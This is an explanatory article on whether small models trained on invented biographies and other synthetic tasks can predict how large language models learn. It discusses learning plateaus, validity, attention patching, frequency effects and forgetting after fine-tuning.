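# Can small synthetic training tasks predict how large language models learn?

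## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Training such a model is expensive and usually happens once, so many researchers who want to know how these models learn train much smaller ones on invented data, such as biographies of people who do not exist, and draw conclusions about the large ones. Whether those conclusions hold depends on which feature of learning they concern and how much the small experiment differs from the large training run.

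### Training and its cost

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model receives passages from a large text collection and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, then changes them so that the token that did come next gets a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

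L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

Before a training run starts, people choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the batch size (the amount of text used for each adjustment). These are part of the training recipe, which also includes the architecture, the data, the optimizer, the length of the run and the random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. During the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. A series of checkpoints lets researchers follow the learning dynamics, meaning how performance and internal mechanisms change during training, as opposed to their final state.

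*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a large training run in unusual detail. The main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 H100 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished version, which the team prices at $2.75 million. The team had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Repeating the large run with one part of the recipe changed or removed, called an ablation, would have cost most of that sum again. A careful comparison needs several repeats, because runs that differ only in their random seed give slightly different results.

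### How a small synthetic experiment differs from a large run

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks how small models learn facts as they train on invented biographies. Its default run makes a useful contrast with Olmo 3.

| | Zucchet and colleagues, default run | Ettinger and colleagues, 32B pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 44 million | 32 billion |
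| Training tokens | at most about 1.05 billion | 5.5 trillion |
| Tokens per adjustment | at most about 65,000 | about 8 million |
| Data | biographies of 64,000 invented people | web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text |
| Main measurement | loss on the tokens that state a fact about a person | benchmarks in mathematics, code and question answering |

The Olmo run had about 700 times as many parameters and 5,000 times as many tokens as a run by Zucchet and colleagues. Training computation grows roughly with the product of the two, so the Olmo run took between three and four million times as much. The smaller scale let Zucchet and colleagues repeat training under many settings. One of their sweeps crossed seven population sizes with five learning rates and five seeds, for a total of 175 runs in 600 hours of training time. Experiments can be even smaller. The model in *Invariant Learning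 Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) has about 50,000 parameters and finishes training in under a minute on a consumer graphics card.

Synthetic tasks also let experimenters control how often each fact occurs and in what wording, because a known procedure generates the data. Differences are easier to see as well. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which compares network architectures on synthetic tasks, contrasts gaps like 90% against 5% on those tasks with gaps of around 2% on real text, which are hard to distinguish from noise. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), adds that large runs are too expensive to repeat for every design under comparison. These points explain why people use synthetic tasks, but they don't show that a gap of 85 points on a synthetic task corresponds to any particular gap in an ordinary run.

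The two columns of the table differ in every row. So if a finding from the small experiment doesn't reappear in the large run, the reason could be the size of the model, the amount of training, the data or the task, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

A synthetic task is a kind of data, and a model of any size can train on it. A proxy model is a smaller or more briefly trained version of a target model that uses the same kind of data. Ettinger and colleagues used proxies with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, to make decisions about the data for Olmo 3. A toy model is a model and task simplified to isolate one phenomenon. The biography experiment falls between a toy model and ordinary practice because its data are artificial but its architecture and optimizer are standard.

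In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu uses "toy model" more widely, for any setup in which the network, the data or both are simple. Liu treats the network and the data separately because a researcher can simplify either one and leave the other alone. Liu also states the common objection to toy models, that what works in the toy may not work in the real model, or may work there for entirely different reasons. In response, Liu proposes interpolation, which means moving from the toy to the real model one feature at a time and looking for the point at which the behaviour changes.

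A model can recall a fact from its weights, where training stored it, or from context, when the fact appears earlier in the current input. It uses its weights to name the capital of France without help, and context to repeat a client's name from page one of a contract. Zucchet and colleagues study recall from weights. In their task, the biography gives the person's name and the type of fact, and the model has to supply the rest. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* measures both abilities in one small model trained on sequences of token pairs. One test uses only rare tokens, so the model can find the answer only in the example pair earlier in the sequence. The other uses only common tokens and leaves the right pair out of the sequence, so the model has to rely on what it stored. Papers call both abilities "associative recall", but a learning curve for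 one is poor evidence about the other.

### Five kinds of prediction

"Small experiments predict large models" can mean at least five things, some much stronger than others. Any of these predictions counts as reliable only if someone stated it before seeing the result and tested it on the target itself, and if it had a real chance of being wrong.

The least demanding prediction concerns the shape of a learning curve. In the biography experiments, the loss on facts drops quickly, barely moves for a while, and then drops again. Zucchet and colleagues found that this plateau lies at the no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach by learning how common each answer is without learning anything about any individual. (If every person studied one of 100 equally common subjects, the baseline for that fact would be ln 100, or about 4.6.) Anyone who predicts a plateau in a large run has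 to say in advance which facts will show it, how flat it will be and how long it will last, because most curves have a stretch that looks flat on some choice of axes. Testing the prediction requires checkpoints close enough together to catch the plateau, and a steady decline has to count as a failure.

Predicting the order in which abilities appear is somewhat more demanding. Researchers have to decide beforehand what threshold counts as an ability appearing, since moving it can change the order. The number of abilities also matters, because a guess about the order of two is right half the time, while five can appear in 120 different orders. Some orders are easy to predict, such as a model learning to solve one-step problems before two-step problems of the same type.

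Shape and order describe a single run, but the direction of an intervention's effect is a comparison between runs, which makes it more expensive to test on large models. For example, Zucchet and colleagues report that the plateau gets shorter when some people occur in the data much more often than others. Testing that on a large model requires training it both with and without the uneven data, and the difference has to exceed the ordinary variation between seeds.

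Ranking alternatives requires getting many such comparisons right at once. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used small proxy models to rank 23 ways of assembling training data, which involves 253 pairs. They checked the result against larger models whose hyperparameters they had tuned separately for each dataset. They also compared a well-known dataset with a version from which the curators had removed repeated text more strictly. On the same 125-million-parameter model, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which one came out ahead. A ranking that changes this easily at one model size is unlikely to hold at another. A fair test also needs a rule for near-ties that is fixed in advance.

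The most demanding kind of prediction gives a value for a threshold, an exponent or a time. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau's length grows almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, an exponent near one, and one could test whether the same exponent holds in ordinary text. The prediction would need a stated tolerance, because otherwise no result could contradict it.

Two forecasts from the open-science project Marin illustrate quantitative tests, though both start from ordinary text rather than a synthetic task. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used a scaling law, a curve fitted to smaller runs, and took 300 times less computation than the run itself. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast for a far larger Marin model,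 with about 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The researchers froze that forecast on 25 August 2026, with observations from less than 4% of the training, and scored it as later measurements arrived. It used five measurements from the target run and four smaller runs. With the smaller runs alone, the same method missed the loss by 0.079 on average. A synthetic experiment provides no measurements from the start of the run it is meant to predict.

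The ordering of the five is rough. For example, forecasting a final loss to within 0.2% may well be easier than ranking two datasets whose final losses differ by 0.1%.

### Effects, recipes and four types of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a notation for what has to carry over. They treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference. Let ψ be a training recipe, a a treatment (a change to the recipe, such as adding mathematical text) and y an outcome, such as a benchmark score. The recipe-specific effect of the treatment is

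τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E averages over the random variation that nobody controls. The ideal experiment would train the target model many times with the treatment and many times without it. At the largest sizes nobody can afford that, so researchers estimate τ from something cheaper.

This notation lets us state the stronger kinds of prediction precisely, with ψ′ as the small recipe. A prediction of direction holds if τ has the same sign under ψ′ as under ψ. A prediction of ranking holds if the effects of several treatments fall in the same order under both. A prediction of quantity holds if the two effects are equal, which is how König and colleagues define the external validity of a proxy recipe, or if there is a known rule for converting one into the other. Predictions about the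 shape of a learning curve or the order in which abilities appear involve no treatment, only y at successive moments under one recipe. The definition of external validity therefore does not cover them, although the step from ψ′ to ψ is just as uncertain.

From the social sciences König and colleagues take a division of validity into four types:

- Statistical validity asks whether an estimate from a few noisy runs is close to the true value. A method that wins with one seed may lose with the next.
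- Internal validity asks whether the estimate reflects a causal effect. Recent models with a new architecture may score higher because their training data are newer too.
- External validity asks whether the effect also holds under the recipe one cares about. A change that helps a model with 1 billion parameters may do nothing for one with 90 billion.
- Construct validity asks whether the treatment and the outcome stand for what the research question is about. Fine-tuning a finished model on private documents for several rounds is a poor stand-in for a single encounter with them in pretraining, and tends to exaggerate how much the model leaks.

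Small controlled experiments can have strong statistical and internal validity, because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. Researchers do not always repeat them, however. Zucchet and colleagues ran five seeds for their main curves and, having seen little variation, one seed for most of the rest. External validity is weaker. König and colleagues hold that experiments with proxy models alone cannot establish that a result extends across scale or across recipes, and that this requires further experiments at a larger scale. The problem is worse for an ability that emerges only above a certain size, because smaller models do not show it at all. Ettinger and colleagues met a version of this problem with Olmo 3. Their small models scored at chance on some benchmarks, so they measured how much probability those models gave to the correct answer, which is a different outcome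 from getting it right.

The claim is nearly a point of logic, because any set of small runs is compatible with a change in behaviour just beyond the largest of them. Small runs still have value. König and colleagues allow that theory can support extending results to larger runs, and that a record of successful forecasts can build up for a particular outcome, as it has for pretraining loss. But successful forecasts of loss don't show that small runs can predict how long a plateau will last or the order in which two abilities will appear.

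König and colleagues discuss cheap substitutes for the model, the treatment and the outcome separately. A proxy model in their sense keeps the original treatment and outcome, and so puts external validity at risk but usually not construct validity. A synthetic task may replace all three. Suppose the question is whether a model with 32 billion parameters would learn facts about people sooner if its training text mentioned a few of them far more often. The treatment is then a change in the mix of documents, and the outcome is accuracy on questions about real people. In the synthetic version a model with 44 million parameters trains on invented people, some of whom occur more often than others, and the outcome is the loss on the tokens that state their birthplaces and employers. The experiment yields τ(a′, y′; ψ′). If both outcomes can share a scale, its distance from the effect of interest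 splits into three parts:

τ(a, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y′; ψ′)
= [τ(a, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y; ψ)], from the change of treatment,
+ [τ(a′, y; ψ) − τ(a′, y′; ψ)], from the change of outcome,
+ [τ(a′, y′; ψ) − τ(a′, y′; ψ′)], from the change of recipe.

These parts can cancel out, so that the synthetic result matches the large model by accident, which is one way Liu's objection could turn out to be right. Researchers can also test the change of recipe by itself by putting the invented facts into the ordinary training text of a larger model and measuring the same outcome there. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did this kind of testing with less compute by placing ten experiments, one of them with texts about fictional entities, in a single pretraining run and altering only 1.8% of the data. This approach works only if the experiments don't disturb one another, and in their tests the interactions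 were negligible.

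## The synthetic biography experiments

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced the invented biographies in 2023, in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a model that answers a question about Abraham Lincoln has extracted the answer from biographical text or was trained on the same question. Nobody can tell with web data, because similar questions could be anywhere in it, so they invented people in order to know every sentence in the training data.

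### The original biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program turned these into six-sentence biographies, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on questions about the other half. Those questions never occurred in training, so a model could answer them only by extracting facts from the biographies.

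Success depended on how varied the text was. Models trained on one fixed biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the attributes from the models' internal activations. With fixed biographies, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the sentences that always came before it rather than to the person. With varied biographies, probes could identify nearly all six attributes before the text stated any of them.

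Only some people needed varied biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of data to measure how much a model can hold. For N people and a model with P parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li define the capacity ratio as

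R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The exponents p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on a name and on a person's attributes, summed over the tokens. A perfect model has p₂ = 0, so the attributes contribute log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits, per person. Its lowest possible p₁ is ln N, because it can do no better than pick one of the N names at random. For 10 million people, the names add 4 bits per person, for a total of about 516 million bits.

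After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most 2 to 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with one parameter for every 1.8 bits of knowledge in the data learned nearly everything, so about 290 million parameters would be enough to learn the facts about the 10 million people. After 100 exposures, models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter.

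Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks to contain. That model would be 14 times larger than the largest one in their basic series, and its training data would have to consist only of facts repeated many times. Their further experiments suggest that this restriction on the data matters. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the drop to a factor of 2. The figure of 2 bits per parameter also depends on the method of measurement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

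### Measuring knowledge during training

Both parts describe what a model has stored by the end of training. Zucchet and colleagues studied how the model acquires that knowledge, which required measuring it at many checkpoints. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on questions would have taken too much compute, so they rewrote the biographies so that every sentence gives the person's full name and the type of fact before the answer. For example, a sentence might begin with a name and "received their education in", and the model then has to predict the university. No fact can be inferred from any other, so a model that does better than guessing must be using something it stored about that person.

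Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 templates for each of the six attributes with the help of a language model. For each person, they set aside five for evaluation and used the other 20 in training. To compose each training biography, the program draws a person, draws one template per attribute and shuffles the sentences. This allows about 46 billion different biographies per person, so exact repeats hardly ever happen. The five evaluation templates differ from person to person, and a template set aside for one person appears in training for about four fifths of the others. The evaluation therefore tests wordings that the model has already seen, but not with that person.

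The main measure is the attribute loss. For each fact, it adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, and then it averages over the six facts. The no-knowledge baseline follows directly from the lists of possible answers that Zucchet and colleagues used, because for equally likely answers it is the natural logarithm of their number:

| Attribute | Possible values | Natural logarithm |
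|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.68 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Company | 500 | 6.21 |
| Birth date (year, month and day drawn independently) | 200 × 12 × 31 = 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

A loss of about 6.8 is therefore equivalent to guessing among about 880 equally likely answers. A lower loss requires some knowledge of individuals, but the average doesn't show how that knowledge is distributed. A loss of 6.1 could mean that the model knows a tenth of the people perfectly or that it knows a little about everyone. So the team also tracked accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right.

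The default run lasts 16,000 steps (parameter updates) with 128 biographies each, so each of the 64,000 people appears about 32 times. The facts and names together come to roughly a tenth of a bit per parameter, far below the capacities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The default experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about how quickly a model learns facts, but very little about what happens when it reaches its capacity.

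### Three phases

Training has three phases, with the plateau in the middle. In a very short first phase, the model learns which answers are possible for each type of fact and how common they are, which brings the attribute loss down to the baseline. During the plateau, accuracy stays near zero. In the last phase, the model learns which facts belong to which person. The same sequence appeared when Zucchet and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, model size and type of network.

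They offer two possible explanations for the plateau. The first, from optimization, is that the parameters may have reached a saddle point, where the loss surface is nearly flat but still slopes down in some direction. The second is statistical. A single biography doesn't show whether the university it mentions is tied to that particular person, so the model may need several biographies of the same person before there is a pattern to learn.

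Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau grew nearly in proportion to the population, which they varied from 4,000 to 256,000 people. If the relation were exactly proportional, each person would appear the same number of times before the plateau ended, whatever the size of the population. They take the nearly proportional growth as support for the statistical explanation, but it doesn't rule out a saddle point. With more people, each one contributes a smaller share of every adjustment, and that could also slow the escape from a flat region.

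Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, also found the plateau when they trained Pythia-160M, an openly available model design with about 160 million parameters, on biographies of 100,000 invented people. It appeared whether each person had one biography or several. They attribute the plateau to word frequency, since template words occur far more often than any name and the model therefore learns to predict from them first. Answers to the same template varied less at a checkpoint from the plateau than at one from the end of training, as one would expect if the model ignores the name during the plateau.

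### What changes during the plateau

These experiments use Transformers, the standard architecture for language models. Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. At each position, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes in information mostly from those with high weights. These weights are called the attention pattern. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and research on pretrained models suggests that they store facts.

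In this account, recall takes three steps. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has stored under that name, and late attention layers move the relevant item to where the answer belongs. Training sends error signals back along the same routes. Until the late attention layers focus on the name, the error from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the place where the fact should be stored. Zucchet and colleagues propose that the plateau lasts until the model has built this route.

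They tested the idea by attention patching. First they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. Then they trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved checkpoints produced on the same text. The rest of the new model learned as usual. If the plateau is the time needed to build good attention patterns, a model that is given those patterns should learn faster.

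Later checkpoints did supply better attention patterns. Most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. The exception was patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse than those of an untrained model. By then the average person has appeared only once or twice, and the model attends mainly to the words that identify the type of fact. Attention to names is low at this stage and rises throughout the plateau.

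Patching is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and loss. It also narrows down the statistical explanation. The new model starts with no information about anybody, yet it has no plateau. Patching must therefore supply something general, probably that the answer depends on the name, rather than a minimum amount of evidence about each person. The experiment does not identify the exact circuit. For that, Zucchet and colleagues rely on measurements of where attention goes, which they call purely correlational and which do not capture what information the attention moves. A trained model's attention patterns can also differ from person to person, so they may give the new model some information beyond where to look.

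Better attention doesn't always solve the problem. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reduced the task to 100 pairs of tokens, each pair representing a fact, placed inside random background sequences. Ten templates determined the background statistics and the positions of the pair. The four-layer networks were far narrower than those of Zucchet and colleagues, but they also learned in stages, first where a fact belongs and then which fact it is.

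Behnia and colleagues then varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared with. When a fact appeared with only one, most of their setups never learned to recall it in the others, however long they trained. Giving such a network the attention patterns of a well-trained model let it put facts in the right place, but recalling them also required a well-trained output layer, the part that turns internal activations into token probabilities. Facts that appeared with nearly all templates took longer to learn, and they traced this delay to the output layer too.

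The two patching results are compatible because Zucchet and colleagues sped up learning in a model that would have learned the task anyway, while Behnia and colleagues patched one that would have failed. But *Facts in Stats* shows that the slow formation of attention patterns is only one possible obstacle to factual recall, and that the wording of the data can determine which obstacle matters.

### Unequal frequencies

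In the runs by Zucchet and colleagues described so far, every person was equally common, unlike in real text. They then varied the frequencies by drawing the i-th person with probability proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 1 frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common person appears a tenth as often as the most common.

The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, for every population size. At higher α it grew longer again, which the team attributes to overfitting on a few very common people. At α = 0.7 in the default run, the most common person would have about 23,000 of the two million biographies and the rarest about ten, whereas equal frequencies would give everyone 32. The most common 1% of people would account for a little under a quarter of the text.

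These figures also show a drawback of uneven frequencies. The model can develop its recall route from the people who appear most often and then use it for everyone else, but it still has to learn the rarer people from far fewer biographies. In the last phase, progress depends mainly on the rarest people, so equal frequencies work best there. Zucchet and colleagues expected, and found, that the best distribution becomes more uneven as the population grows or the training gets shorter, because the plateau then takes up more of the run. They think this partly explains the celebrity effect that Allen-Zhu and Li reported.

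If the best distribution depends on the phase, it makes sense to change it during training. In the team's warm-up schedule, the model trains on a small group of people for a while and then on everybody. This beat every fixed distribution they tried, especially for large populations. Learning fewer people does not explain the benefit. A model trained on only 83,000 people with equal frequencies learned 97.7% of the facts about them, equivalent to all the facts about roughly 81,000 people. The warm-up model learned 94.9% of the facts about 128,000 people, equivalent to all the facts about more than 121,000. The frequency experiments used one seed per setting, and the team chose the best schedule from a grid of settings, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

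Equal frequencies may also make the plateau look more typical than it is. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) compares models of different sizes on facts with equal and power-law frequencies. With equal frequencies, loss barely changes with model size up to a critical capacity, then drops sharply. With power-law frequencies, loss declines steadily as size increases, because the models learn facts roughly in order of how common they are. This comparison is across model sizes, so it does not settle how loss changes during a single training run. But if a model learns facts of different frequencies at different times, its average loss could fall smoothly even if the loss on each fact had a plateau.

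### People who arrive after training

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. For an unknown name, a model should fall back on the overall frequencies, which gives a loss of about 6.8. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on these people rose above that baseline, which means the models were confidently predicting wrong answers. The team calls this hallucination. It began at about the same time as correct recall of the people in the training data. The models were less confident about the unseen people, so their confidence gave some indication of which answers to trust. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses "hallucination" for a different problem, in which a model fine-tuned on new facts makes errors about facts it previously got right.

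That second problem also appeared in the biography models. Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the model had learned very little about the new people. The drop was larger when there were more new people. Adding biographies of the original people to the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

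The loss on the original people rose to near the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero. A model that still gets some facts right can have the same loss as one that never learned any, because confident wrong answers about other facts raise its loss.

Fine-tuning did no such damage when the model had already been trained on the people. In one run with 128,000 people, the model recalled about half of the facts about the less common ones. Further training on those people raised that share to nearly 70% without a sudden drop. The harm therefore seems to come from unfamiliar names rather than from a narrower dataset.

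Zucchet and colleagues locate the damage in the feed-forward layers, where new associations overwrite old ones. Their evidence is that attention patterns remained stable during fine-tuning, and that a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention had the same rapid loss when it learned new pairs of names and answers. Overwriting is therefore enough to produce the effect, but it may not be the only cause in the larger model.

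Wang, Shang and colleagues also found this damage, but their results complicate the explanation. They took models that had learned biographies of 100,000 people and trained them on biographies of 20,000 more. Accuracy on the first token of an answer about the original people fell from about 95% to 9% in Pythia-160M and to 25% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. When old biographies made up a tenth of the new training data, the Qwen model's accuracy stayed at 94%. They report accuracy only at the end of training, so their results would not show a temporary drop like the one Zucchet and colleagues observed.

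In another version, the replayed biographies covered only half of the original people, and accuracy over all of them was 83%. If the replayed half stayed at about 94%, the other half must have averaged a little over 70%, far above the 25% without replay. Replaying some people's biographies therefore apparently protects facts about the others, which is hard to explain if each new fact just overwrites a few old ones. It suggests that part of the damage affects something that many facts share.

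### Recall in an unfamiliar form

A model uses the same retrieval process for different facts. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses invented biographies to distinguish losing a fact from losing the ability to answer in the required format. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) examined the same distinction for facts a model is learning for the first time. They took pretrained models, Pythia-410M in most experiments, and trained them in two stages on the capitals of fictional countries.

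Jang and colleagues first trained one model on 1,000 facts written only as plain statements ("The capital of A is B") and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as plain statements. Given the beginning of one of these new statements, both models completed it correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), a form absent from both stages of training, the model trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%. The statement-only model still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts. Training on several forms in the first stage helped considerably even when the facts in that stage were false.

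Zucchet and colleagues treat accuracy in completing biographies as a stand-in for the accuracy that a model would reach on questions after fine-tuning. Their evaluation sentences all have forms that the model has practised on other people, and Jang and colleagues found that retrieval transfers under this condition. The end of the plateau is therefore the point at which a model begins to recall facts in familiar kinds of sentence. The attribute loss doesn't measure how well the model would recall them in unfamiliar kinds. Jang and colleagues also note that learning facts from natural text may involve mechanisms that their controlled training leaves out.

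### From invented people to natural text

Zucchet and colleagues measured the phases, the effect of patching, the effect of frequency and the damage from fine-tuning in models trained only on invented biographies. Their discussion adds ideas that they explicitly describe as speculative. They suggest that abrupt transitions also occur within individual tasks when a model trains on natural text, and that a plateau appears whenever the main obstacle to a task is forming a new circuit. They also suggest that synthetic data could be useful early in pretraining, because the final model doesn't retain facts presented before the plateau ends. Finally, they suggest that some abilities that seem to emerge with size may result from the longer training that larger models receive. None of the experiments tested these ideas on natural text.

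The team does give a reason to expect some carry-over. They varied the wording and shuffled the sentences because Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained this way store facts at the person's name, which is also where other researchers have found them in pretrained models. This is a good reason to think that the small models end up with a similar mechanism, but a weaker reason to think that they acquire it in the same way, because two models can develop the same mechanism at different speeds and in a different order. A model that trains on natural text can use attention to names for many other purposes, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and might build much of the mechanism before using it to recall facts.

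The baseline is also harder to define for real people. In the invented data, a name carries no information about the answer, so until a model learns about individuals, its loss can settle at only one level. A real surname gives clues about a person's language and likely birthplace, and a birthplace gives clues about a university. A model can learn such regularities one at a time and reduce its loss on facts about people it has learned nothing specific about. In natural text, the flat stretch in the biography curves could therefore become a slow decline, even if the model were developing the same mechanism for recalling facts.

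## What varying size, architecture and hyperparameters can establish

A plateau in one small model could be an accident of the chosen settings. The usual check is to change the settings and train again. Zucchet and colleagues did this for six factors and found qualitatively similar learning curves each time, with the same three phases. They also published the full grid of settings, so readers can work out how wide a range the checks cover.

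### The six factors

| Factor | Values | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0016 | 16 |
| Weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 100 |
| Batch size, in biographies | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 | 16 |
| Number of people | 4,000 to 256,000, doubling each time | 64 |
| Parameters | 44, 163 and 400 million | 9 |
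| How information moves between positions | attention, or the recurrent block of a network called Hawk | – |

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, instead of accessing earlier tokens directly, as attention does.

Every run used invented biographies with independent facts and the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate that started at its maximum and declined along a cosine curve. Except in the sweep over the number of people, each setting had only one seed, so a small difference between two curves may be noise.

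The smallest of the three models has 44 million parameters, and the largest has nine times as many. A model with 32 billion parameters is another 80 times larger, so the tested sizes cover only about a third of the distance from 44 million to 32 billion on a logarithmic scale. The largest batch held at most about 262,000 tokens, a thirtieth of Olmo 3's batch size. Model size also combines depth and width. The smallest model has 8 layers and the other two have 12, while the width (the number of values that represent each token) triples from 512 to 1,536, so the sweep provides little evidence about the effect of depth.

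A weak trend is easy to overlook over such a short range. If the length of the plateau grew in proportion to the number of parameters to the power 0.2, it would increase by a factor of 1.6 across the tested sizes, and many people would still call the curves similar. Between 44 million and 32 billion parameters, it would increase by a factor of 3.7.

Zucchet and colleagues also conclude that the length of the plateau depends more on the data distribution than on model size. They varied the population 64-fold and model size only ninefold, so the two effects should be compared per doubling. Their conclusion is probably right within the tested range, because the plateau nearly doubles when the population does, and an equally strong effect of size would have changed its length about ninefold. A weaker effect of size could still add up over the remaining factor of 80 in size.

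### Combinations that nobody ran

Changing one factor at a time leaves most combinations untested. If each of the six factors had just two values, a default and an alternative, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The default and the six single changes make up 7 of them.

The missing combinations matter when factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. For two factors, the interaction is

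I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

where y₀₀ is the outcome with both at their defaults, y₁₀ and y₀₁ are the outcomes with one of them changed, and y₁₁ is the outcome with both changed. One-at-a-time experiments measure three of these four numbers and never y₁₁. If the plateau lasts 4,000 steps by default, 5,000 in a larger model and 5,000 with a larger batch, adding the two effects suggests 6,000 steps for a larger model with a larger batch. The true figure could be 20,000, or there could be no plateau at all.

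The actual design was better than this, because Zucchet and colleagues repeated every comparison at all five learning rates. If each factor had only two values, this design would cover 12 of the 64 combinations and vary five of the 15 possible pairs of factors together. With the real numbers of values, and excluding training length, the sweeps cover 90 of 5,250 combinations, or 1.7%. In most experiments, however, the team kept only the learning rate with the lowest final training loss. That is a sensible way to tune each setting, but it doesn't show how the learning rate alters the effect of the other factors.

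Ten pairs of factors remain untested, including model size with number of people. This pair may be the most important for predicting a large run, which has both more parameters and more facts to learn. A large run changes nearly every factor at once, so adding the separate effects predicts the outcome only if the interactions are small.

In the two-value version, testing a well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to estimate all 15 pairwise interactions, if interactions among four or more factors are negligible.

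Within these limits, the sweeps show that the three phases aren't specific to one learning rate or batch size. Hawk, a recurrent network without attention, also has the plateau, so attention isn't necessary for it. This matters because the patching experiments had traced the plateau to the slow formation of attention patterns. Either the plateau has a more general cause, or different causes produce similar curves. Zucchet and colleagues favour a general cause and argue that their explanation in terms of error signals applies to other architectures too. The attention-patching method has no direct counterpart in a recurrent network, so this remains plausible but untested.

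None of the sweeps shows that the phases persist outside the tested ranges or in a different kind of text. Varying a seventh hyperparameter wouldn't change that if every run used the same biographies.

### Ablations that break the effect

In a separate experiment, Zucchet and colleagues varied the biographies themselves, training models with and without shuffling the six sentences, and with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training templates for each type of fact. This time they tested every combination, at five learning rates. Shuffling was crucial, and the models also needed some variety in wording.

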